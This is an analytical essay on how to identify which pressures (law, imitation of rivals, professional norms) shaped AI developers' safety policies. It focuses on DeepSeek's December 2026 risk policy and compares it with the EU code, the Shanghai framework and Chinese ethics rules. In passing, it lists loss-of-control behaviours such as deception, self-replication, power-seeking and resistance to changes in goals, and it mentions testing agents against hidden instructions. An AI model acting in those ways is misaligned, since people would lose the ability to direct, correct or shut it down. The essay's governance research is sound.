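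## How can one tell which pressure produced a safety practice?

Usually nobody can tell from the practice alone, because a law, a rival's example and a professional standard can all lead a company to write the same document. Dates, odd details of wording and what companies do once a pressure disappears can narrow the possibilities. The wording of DeepSeek's December 2026 risk policy points quite clearly to a European text, a Chinese research framework and a Chinese rule on ethics committees, but it doesn't show why DeepSeek wanted a policy.

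### Three pressures, one outcome

xAI published its draft framework in February 2025. By then the deadline that companies had accepted at Seoul had arrived, four American-owned rivals had published frameworks, and METR had been promoting such policies since 2023. A researcher could credit the governments, the rivals or the specialists, since each would lead us to expect a framework from xAI at about that time.

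In 1999 Mark Mizruchi and Lisa Fein found this problem throughout the research on isomorphism. They examined 26 articles that had tried to measure the pressures, and only two had measured all three. The measures also overlapped, so one researcher's sign of copying could have been another's sign of coercion or professional norms. Researchers who measure only copying will tend to attribute the effects of the other two pressures to it.

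Ties between company boards can spread a practice through professional norms or through imitation. Heugens and Lander (2007), in *Testing the Strength of the Iron Cage*, count them as a channel for professional norms, because directors who meet their peers learn what those peers consider proper. But a director who sits on two boards can also carry a tactic from one company to the other without anyone thinking it proper. A safety researcher who moves from Google DeepMind to Anthropic may likewise bring a sense of duty, a rival's practice to copy, or both.

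### What 51 studies found

Heugens and Lander also tried to compare the strength of the pressures. They conducted a meta-analysis of 234 results from 51 studies, averaging the results and correcting for known sources of error. Each result is a correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The last column gives the range that should contain 80% of the true correlations across different settings.

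| Relationship | Results | Average correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coercive pressure and likeness | 56 | 0.07 | −0.16 to 0.30 |
| Mimetic pressure and likeness | 89 | 0.09 | 0.04 to 0.13 |
| Normative pressure and likeness | 39 | 0.10 | −0.09 to 0.28 |
| Likeness and symbolic benefits, such as reputation | 16 | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.28 |
| Likeness and substantive benefits, such as share price | 34 | 0.24 | −0.15 to 0.63 |

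Heugens and Lander concluded that the evidence strongly supports mimetic pressure and gives mixed support to coercive and normative pressure, and that organisations which conform gain symbolic benefits but not reliably substantive ones. Both conclusions are about how consistent the effects are. Mimetic pressure is the only one of the three whose whole range is above zero, but its average is slightly lower than that of normative pressure. The average substantive benefit is larger than the symbolic one, but it varies so much that in some settings conforming seems to hurt. Heugens and Lander blur the difference between consistency and size when they describe the mimetic relationship as the strongest of the three.

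All three pressures correlate very weakly with likeness. Each accounts for less than 1% of the variation in it, as measured by the squared correlation. The correlations must be small partly because the measures are crude, but they are still a reason not to name any one pressure as *the* cause of a practice.

The mimetic result may also be less reliable than it looks. It draws on about 6.4 million observations, compared with 92,000 for coercive pressure and 65,000 for normative pressure. About 97% of the 6.4 million come from studies of frequency-based imitation, in which organisations adopt a practice because many others have. The method gives large samples more weight, so a few very large studies probably account for much of the consistency.

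Frequency-based imitation is also the easiest kind of copying to confuse with something else. If a new law pushes companies to adopt a practice one after another, the number of earlier adopters rises before each new adoption, and that number may appear to be the cause in a statistical model. For outcome-based imitation, where organisations copy a practice because it seems to have worked for others, the average correlation was below 0.02.

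Heugens and Lander found that formal credentials had a correlation of 0.31 with similarity between organisations, while professional networks had one of only 0.08, although the figure for credentials rests on seven results. AI safety has many professional networks but no licence, so by these figures its normative pressure should be fairly weak. Studies that measured organisations at one point in time also found larger effects than studies that followed them over time. Heugens and Lander suggest that organisations may grow alike in bursts and later drift apart. A comparison of frameworks made in 2025, when several rules were about to take effect, might have coincided with such a burst.

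### Explanations outside the theory

Companies can also become alike without any concern for legitimacy. Market selection, for example, could spread a safety practice through customers. If banks refused to buy from developers that hadn't tested their agents against hidden instructions, those developers would have to run the tests or lose the banks' business.

Companies may also solve the same technical problem separately. Anyone who publishes a model's weights can work out that the chatbot's filters won't go with them, so a test with the filters on is weak evidence of how the published model will behave. Two developers could independently reach that conclusion in the same month.

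Learning from what works is harder to distinguish from copying, because in both cases one company takes a practice from another. A company that adopted the practice because of evidence should drop it if the evidence turns out to be wrong, whereas one that copied it for the sake of appearances should drop it when respected companies do. Heugens and Lander count outcome-based imitation as mimetic, but a company with good evidence about outcomes has a sensible reason to imitate, and the theory of isomorphism adds little to that explanation.

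Learning is a more plausible explanation for some practices than for others. A developer can measure how many attacks a filter blocks, publish the figure and let others check it, but nobody can yet measure how many catastrophes an ethics committee prevents. Learning could therefore explain much of the similarity in filters and tests, but probably little of the similarity in committees and thresholds.

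### What each explanation predicts

The predictions below are inferences from the theory and its rivals, not findings about AI developers.

| Explanation | Timing | Wording | Who adopts first | If the pressure goes away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coercive pressure | Close to a law, a deadline or an official request | Close to the official text | Companies that depend most on the authority | Companies drop the practice or do less of it |
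| Mimetic pressure | Soon after a respected company, then one after another | Close to that company's document, oddities included | Companies least sure what to do | The practice fades once people know what works, or once the admired company loses its standing |
| Normative pressure | After specialists agree on a standard or join the company | The specialists' own terms | Companies that employ many specialists | The practice outlasts a change in the law but weakens if the specialists leave |
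| Market selection | Gradually, as customers switch | Whatever buyers ask for | Companies with demanding customers | Companies stop paying for it |
| Same problem, solved separately | When a company's own models reach the problem | Different words for a similar measure | Companies with the most capable models | The practice ends when the problem does |
| Learning from what works | After evidence of results appears | Tied to the evidence | Companies able to see and judge the evidence | Companies change the practice when the evidence changes |

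The last column would be the most informative, but pressures rarely disappear cleanly. One partly did in January 2025, when President Trump rescinded the Biden executive order that had required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind still issued new versions of their frontier safety frameworks between April and September. If the order had been sustaining these frameworks, the American companies should have neglected them afterwards. The new versions therefore count against the order as the cause, but not against coercion in general, because the EU's code and California's law were both in preparation.

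The table also gives each practice a single cause. A policy's existence, timing, content and persistence can have different causes, so it is often better to ask about each separately. A legal department might want a policy because of a European deadline and ask the safety team to draft it, and the safety team might start from work its members had read and respected. In that case, state pressure explains why the policy exists and professional norms explain its content.

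### What DeepSeek's policy contains

DeepSeek's policy is a good case for this approach because its features have several possible origins. The company published the 12-page summary on its website on the evening of 3 December 2026. By the next day it was gone, according to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article by the Shanghai news outlet 观察者网 that relies on copies saved by users. The article gives no reason for the removal. DeepSeek may have been correcting the document or reconsidering it, so it is unclear whether the policy is in force as published.

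According to *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛* (赵, 2026), DeepSeek's policy covers four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. In each area, testers must ask in turn what the model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the safeguards available in that release channel reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Liu says DeepSeek asks about inclination because a model that can deceive people but has no tendency to do so poses a different risk from one that also has the tendency.

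After these tests, which DeepSeek repeats without its online filters if it plans to publish the weights, it places the model in a tier, separately for each area of risk. Let c be the candidate model's level in one area, o the level of the strongest model whose weights anyone can download, and f the level of the leading models that companies offer only through controlled access. The tiers are

L1 if c < o; L2 if o ≤ c < f; L3 if c ≥ f.

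A model could be L1 for biology and L3 for cyberattacks, and its average ability across all areas doesn't affect its level. L1 models need only the ordinary safety checks before DeepSeek publishes their weights, while L2 and L3 models also need a red-line analysis and the ethics committee's approval. For L2 models, DeepSeek must prefer safeguards that still work after publication and consider releasing the models in stages. For L3 models, the analysis must show a sufficient safety margin.

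程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, gives the fullest account of how DeepSeek estimates risk. Its staff record the severity and likelihood of a harm, how uncertain they are and why, how much the model adds to existing risk, and the total accumulated risk. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek won't go ahead with the release. It can pause, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability.

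DeepSeek's safeguards come in three layers. It filters training data and fine-tunes the model, adds filters to its online services, and publishes weights with documentation and licence terms that cover the four risks. After publication, it follows outside research and reports about the model. It also promises to protect its weights against theft, which makes sense even though it gives weights away, because a thief might take a model it had decided not to publish.

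DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. They come from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and DeepSeek can invite outside experts when needed. The committee oversees the policy, considers major changes to it and receives reports of serious incidents. ChinaTechNews also reports that the staff who evaluate a model must be organisationally independent of those who manage its release. The Chinese accounts don't mention this rule, and ChinaTechNews is not a careful source, since it places DeepSeek in Beijing rather than Hangzhou.

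### Where the four risks came from

The four risks resemble those in the EU code, and their definitions are even closer to the code's. The code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It then lists seven behaviours that could lead to it: self-reasoning, self-replication, self-improvement, deception, resistance to changes in goals, power-seeking, and creating or improving AI systems autonomously. According to 赵, DeepSeek's summary gives the same definition and lists the same behaviours in the same order.

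"Self-reasoning" matters most here because its meaning is far from obvious. Someone drawing up a list of dangerous behaviours from scratch might well think of deception and self-replication, but would be unlikely to come up with self-reasoning. Scholars who work out which old manuscripts were copied from which look for shared mistakes for a similar reason, since two scribes seldom make the same strange error independently.

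Other definitions match too. For biological and chemical weapons, 观察者网 reports that DeepSeek considers whether a model lowers the barriers to design, development, acquisition, release, distribution and use. The EU code lists the same six stages in the same order. For manipulation, both texts mention that a model might reach large populations and influential decision-makers through persuasion or deception. DeepSeek also attributes "systemic risk" to models' "high-impact" dual-use capabilities, and the AI Act defines systemic risk by reference to "high-impact capabilities".

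DeepSeek's drafters therefore very likely worked from the EU code, or from a text that had borrowed from it, rather than arriving at the same wording independently. This doesn't establish that European law caused DeepSeek to write the policy. The definitions could have reached DeepSeek through METR's free template, which draws mainly on the code, or through a Chinese framework.

DeepSeek also left out radiological and nuclear attacks, which the code lists along with chemical and biological ones. A company that wrote its policy mainly to satisfy the EU's AI Office would have had little reason to drop them. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's first evaluations under its framework also covered only biological and chemical weapons, so DeepSeek may have taken its scope from the laboratory and its wording from Europe. Or its staff may have had no way to test for nuclear risks, which even American developers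 do with government help.

### Where the red lines came from

ChinaTechNews and 观察者网 both link the policy to the Shanghai framework, and 观察者网 reports that DeepSeek based its red-line analysis on version 2.0. The policy has five red lines across the four areas and defines them by the framework's three considerations of setting, source of threat and capabilities.

DeepSeek also had direct contact with Concordia AI, one of the organisations behind the framework. 程 reports that DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to evaluate its V4-Pro model, and that Concordia AI published the results on 25 November, eight days before the policy appeared. So people who had helped write the framework were testing DeepSeek's model while its staff were presumably working on the policy. Outsiders are unlikely to find much stronger evidence of a professional channel in public documents.

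Even so, the existence of a channel through which a norm could spread does not show that the norm produced the practice. DeepSeek might have hired Concordia AI because its staff thought it right to have outsiders test a powerful model before publishing it. It might also have done so to please a regulator, or because citing a well-known Chinese framework makes a policy look respectable in China.

### Where the committee came from

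The number seven comes from China's trial measures on the ethical review of science and technology, which took effect in December 2023. The measures require a review committee to have at least seven members, with one chair and several vice-chairs. They also require organisations working on AI to set up such a committee if their research involves ethically sensitive areas. DeepSeek calls its body a science and technology ethics committee, the term used in the measures.

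The EU code is a weaker match. According to DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from the European Commission's digital department, Measure 8.1 of the code requires companies to allocate four responsibilities:

- overseeing risk;
- owning it, which means answering for how the company manages it;
- supporting and monitoring that work;
- providing assurance that it is effective.

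DeepSeek's committee could take on the first of these, but DG CNECT's summary of the measure mentions neither a committee nor a number of members. If ChinaTechNews is right about independent evaluators, that rule would fit the code's concept of assurance better than the Chinese measures.

DeepSeek's committee doesn't fully match the Chinese measures either. The measures require some members from outside the organisation, whereas DeepSeek invites outsiders only when necessary. They were also written for reviewing research projects, but DeepSeek has its committee approve the release of weights. Most likely, DeepSeek took a form that Chinese law had made familiar and used it for a decision that neither Chinese nor European law assigns to such a body. Coercive pressure would then explain the committee's form but not its most important power.

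### Where the tests and tiers came from

Tests without filters are poor evidence for any of the three pressures, because any company that publishes weights has the same technical reason to run them. DeepSeek may still have read the Concordia AI and Z.ai companion for open-weight models, published in November, which makes a similar point about judging a model by what an attacker could do with the weights. Concordia AI's evaluation of DeepSeek also compared results with and without filters.

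The tiers compare a model with those of other developers because publishing a model adds little danger if people can already download one that is better at hacking. This differs from mimetic pressure, since a developer can compare its model with a rival's without copying how the rival manages risk.

This logic has a drawback that DeepSeek's absolute red lines only partly address. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the strongest open-weight model scores 60 on a test of hacking and the leading restricted models score 80. A candidate that scores 65 is L2 and needs a red-line analysis and the committee's approval. If another company then releases an open-weight model that scores 70, the same candidate becomes L1 and needs neither. One careless release would lower the requirements for everyone who uses such a scheme, although no model had become safer. The instruction to record cumulative risk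 might prevent this, but only if staff give it weight when a model is in the lowest tier.

DeepSeek could have taken the idea from American companies, whose clauses about less careful rivals rest on similar reasoning. This remains a guess because the details differ: OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements after a rival's release, while DeepSeek made comparison with rivals the normal starting point for every release. DeepSeek's competitive position seems enough to explain its rule, because a company whose business depends on publishing weights needs a rule that lets it keep publishing most of them.

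| Feature | Closest match | How much the match shows |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions of the four risks | EU code | Very likely borrowed, directly or through another text |
| Red lines | Shanghai framework 2.0 | Borrowed, by DeepSeek's own reported account |
| Committee of at least seven | Chinese ethics-review measures | Probably borrowed, then given a new task |
| Tests without filters | Companion for open-weight models | Little, since the technical reason is obvious |
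| Tiers set against rivals | Rival clauses in American frameworks | Very little |

### What the dates add

The timing of DeepSeek's policy fits nearly every explanation. The policy came sixteen months after the EU's duties for the most advanced models began and four months after the Commission gained the power to enforce them. It also came three months after version 3.0 of the Chinese government's framework, eight days after Concordia AI's evaluation and three days after the news of Anthropic's pause. 观察者网 also mentions that Alibaba and Tencent recently announced they would reduce their advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks.

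Three days is not enough to write a policy and set up a committee, so Anthropic's pause can at most have influenced when DeepSeek published. The other dates are harder to separate. The publication date also doesn't show when DeepSeek began the work. Chang and Hsiao relayed a report that the company had carried out a frontier risk evaluation by 2025, so parts of the policy may describe what staff had been doing for a year or more.

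The best guess is that professional contacts explain the policy's red lines and Chinese law explains its committee. European law may well be why DeepSeek wrote a policy about "systemic risk" at all, since the law uses that term and its penalties had just taken effect. But a Chinese company that wanted to look like a responsible global developer would also have used the most respected vocabulary available, and in 2026 much of it came from the EU code.

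### Comparing companies that the EU can reach with those it can't

Researchers could learn more by comparing companies under different pressures. The AI Act covers only those Chinese developers that offer an advanced enough model in Europe. If European law drives the content of developers' policies, the covered companies' policies should have moved further towards the EU code after August 2026 than the other companies' policies did.

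To measure this, researchers could draw up a list of the elements the code requires and record what share of them each company has adopted. With E for companies the law covers, N for those it doesn't, and 1 and 2 for before and after enforcement began, the estimated effect is

(E2 − E1) − (N2 − N1).

Subtracting the change among the companies not covered removes the effect of anything that influenced all the companies alike, such as a frightening incident. Suppose the covered companies went from 20% of the elements to 70%, and the others from 15% to 40%. The estimate would be 50 − 25 = 25 percentage points.

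The approach assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the law, which is doubtful. Companies with customers in Europe are probably larger and have more staff to write policies. If companies outside the law's reach copied those within it, the calculation would understate the law's effect. A company that publishes its model weights can hardly keep them out of Europe, so few important Chinese developers may be clearly outside the law's reach.

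The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, which allows a finer comparison. Models just above and just below this threshold are technically similar, so if developers treat them very differently, the law is probably the reason. However, few models are near the threshold, and a company can choose to keep a model just below it.

There are perhaps a dozen serious Chinese developers, too few for any of this to produce precise statistics. It would still be better than studying only companies that have a policy, because that can't show whether the supposed cause was equally present at companies that did nothing. Beckert notes that research in this tradition has concentrated on how organisations grow alike and neglected how they diverge.

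### Before and after a deadline

Legal deadlines allow a second test. If companies write policies because the law requires them to, new policies and revisions should cluster just before the deadline, and companies just below the law's size threshold should write and revise much less. If companies copy one another, revisions should follow a prominent rival's new version, regardless of legal deadlines. Researchers could run this test now, because California's January 2026 deadline and the start of EU enforcement that August have both passed.

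New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, so researchers still have time to record their predictions. The test is imperfect because most of the companies concerned already comply with California's similar law, but researchers could study how companies respond where the two laws differ. If companies change only the parts that New York requires and California doesn't, law is shaping the content of their practices. If they change nothing until one respected company does, they are more likely to be copying that company.

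A repeal would be more informative than a new law. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, researchers could see which companies shortened their frameworks, cut testing staff or stopped reporting incidents. Companies that kept all of these practices would have some other reason for doing so, but that reason could be habit, which may take years to fade.

### Asking the people who wrote the policy

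Interviews can provide information that documents leave out. Questions about events are the most useful, because people remember what they did more reliably than why they did it, and most people prefer to give respectable motives. An interviewer could ask who first proposed a policy, which texts the drafters had open, what they took out and who insisted on it. Asking to see the first draft will be more informative than asking whether the developer copied Anthropic.

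Asking staff where a policy's definitions came from would help separate the explanations directly. If a drafter remembers that the legal team brought in the EU's definitions, coercion becomes more likely. A professional norm becomes more likely if a safety researcher says she had already used them for a year because everyone in her field did. Interviews should also include staff who argued against the policy, since they have less reason to present it favorably.

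The main obstacle is access to insiders. Developers bind their staff to secrecy, and an employee of a Chinese company may take a risk by telling a foreign researcher what a regulator asked for in private. Researchers who rely on interviews will therefore tend to underestimate informal state pressure, especially where it is strongest. They could partly correct for this by interviewing former employees, outside evaluators and the consultants who advise several companies.

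### Comparing the texts

Comparing texts is cheaper and needs nobody's permission. For a new policy A and a possible source B, a simple measure is

C = five-word sequences in A that also occur in B / all five-word sequences in A.

If A contains 2,000 different sequences and 300 of them occur in the EU code, C is 0.15. To judge whether that is high, researchers need a baseline, such as the score of policies companies wrote before the code's first draft appeared. They should also remove stock phrases that every such document contains.

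When several sources share a passage, as METR's template and the EU code do, researchers have to look for passages that occur in only one of them, or for small changes that one source introduced and the new policy repeats. Dates can also rule out a source. If a phrase first appears in one company's April policy and then in another's September policy, the September policy can't be the source of the April one, though both may have taken the phrase from a third text.

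Chinese documents add a further difficulty, because translation doesn't preserve five-word sequences. Researchers could compare a Chinese policy with a Chinese translation of the European code, or compare lists and the order of their items, which stay the same in translation. The seven behaviours in DeepSeek's definition of loss of control would have been easy to find this way.

The removal of DeepSeek's summary may provide an unusually good opportunity to identify the pressure behind a practice. Users have kept the 3 December version, so if DeepSeek publishes a new one, anyone can compare the two. If the new version added outsiders to the committee, that would suggest that the company or a regulator had noticed the gap with the Chinese ethics measures. If it added nuclear risks, that would suggest attention to the EU. If it replaced "systemic risk" with terms from the Chinese government's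 own framework, pressure from that government would be the first explanation to suspect.
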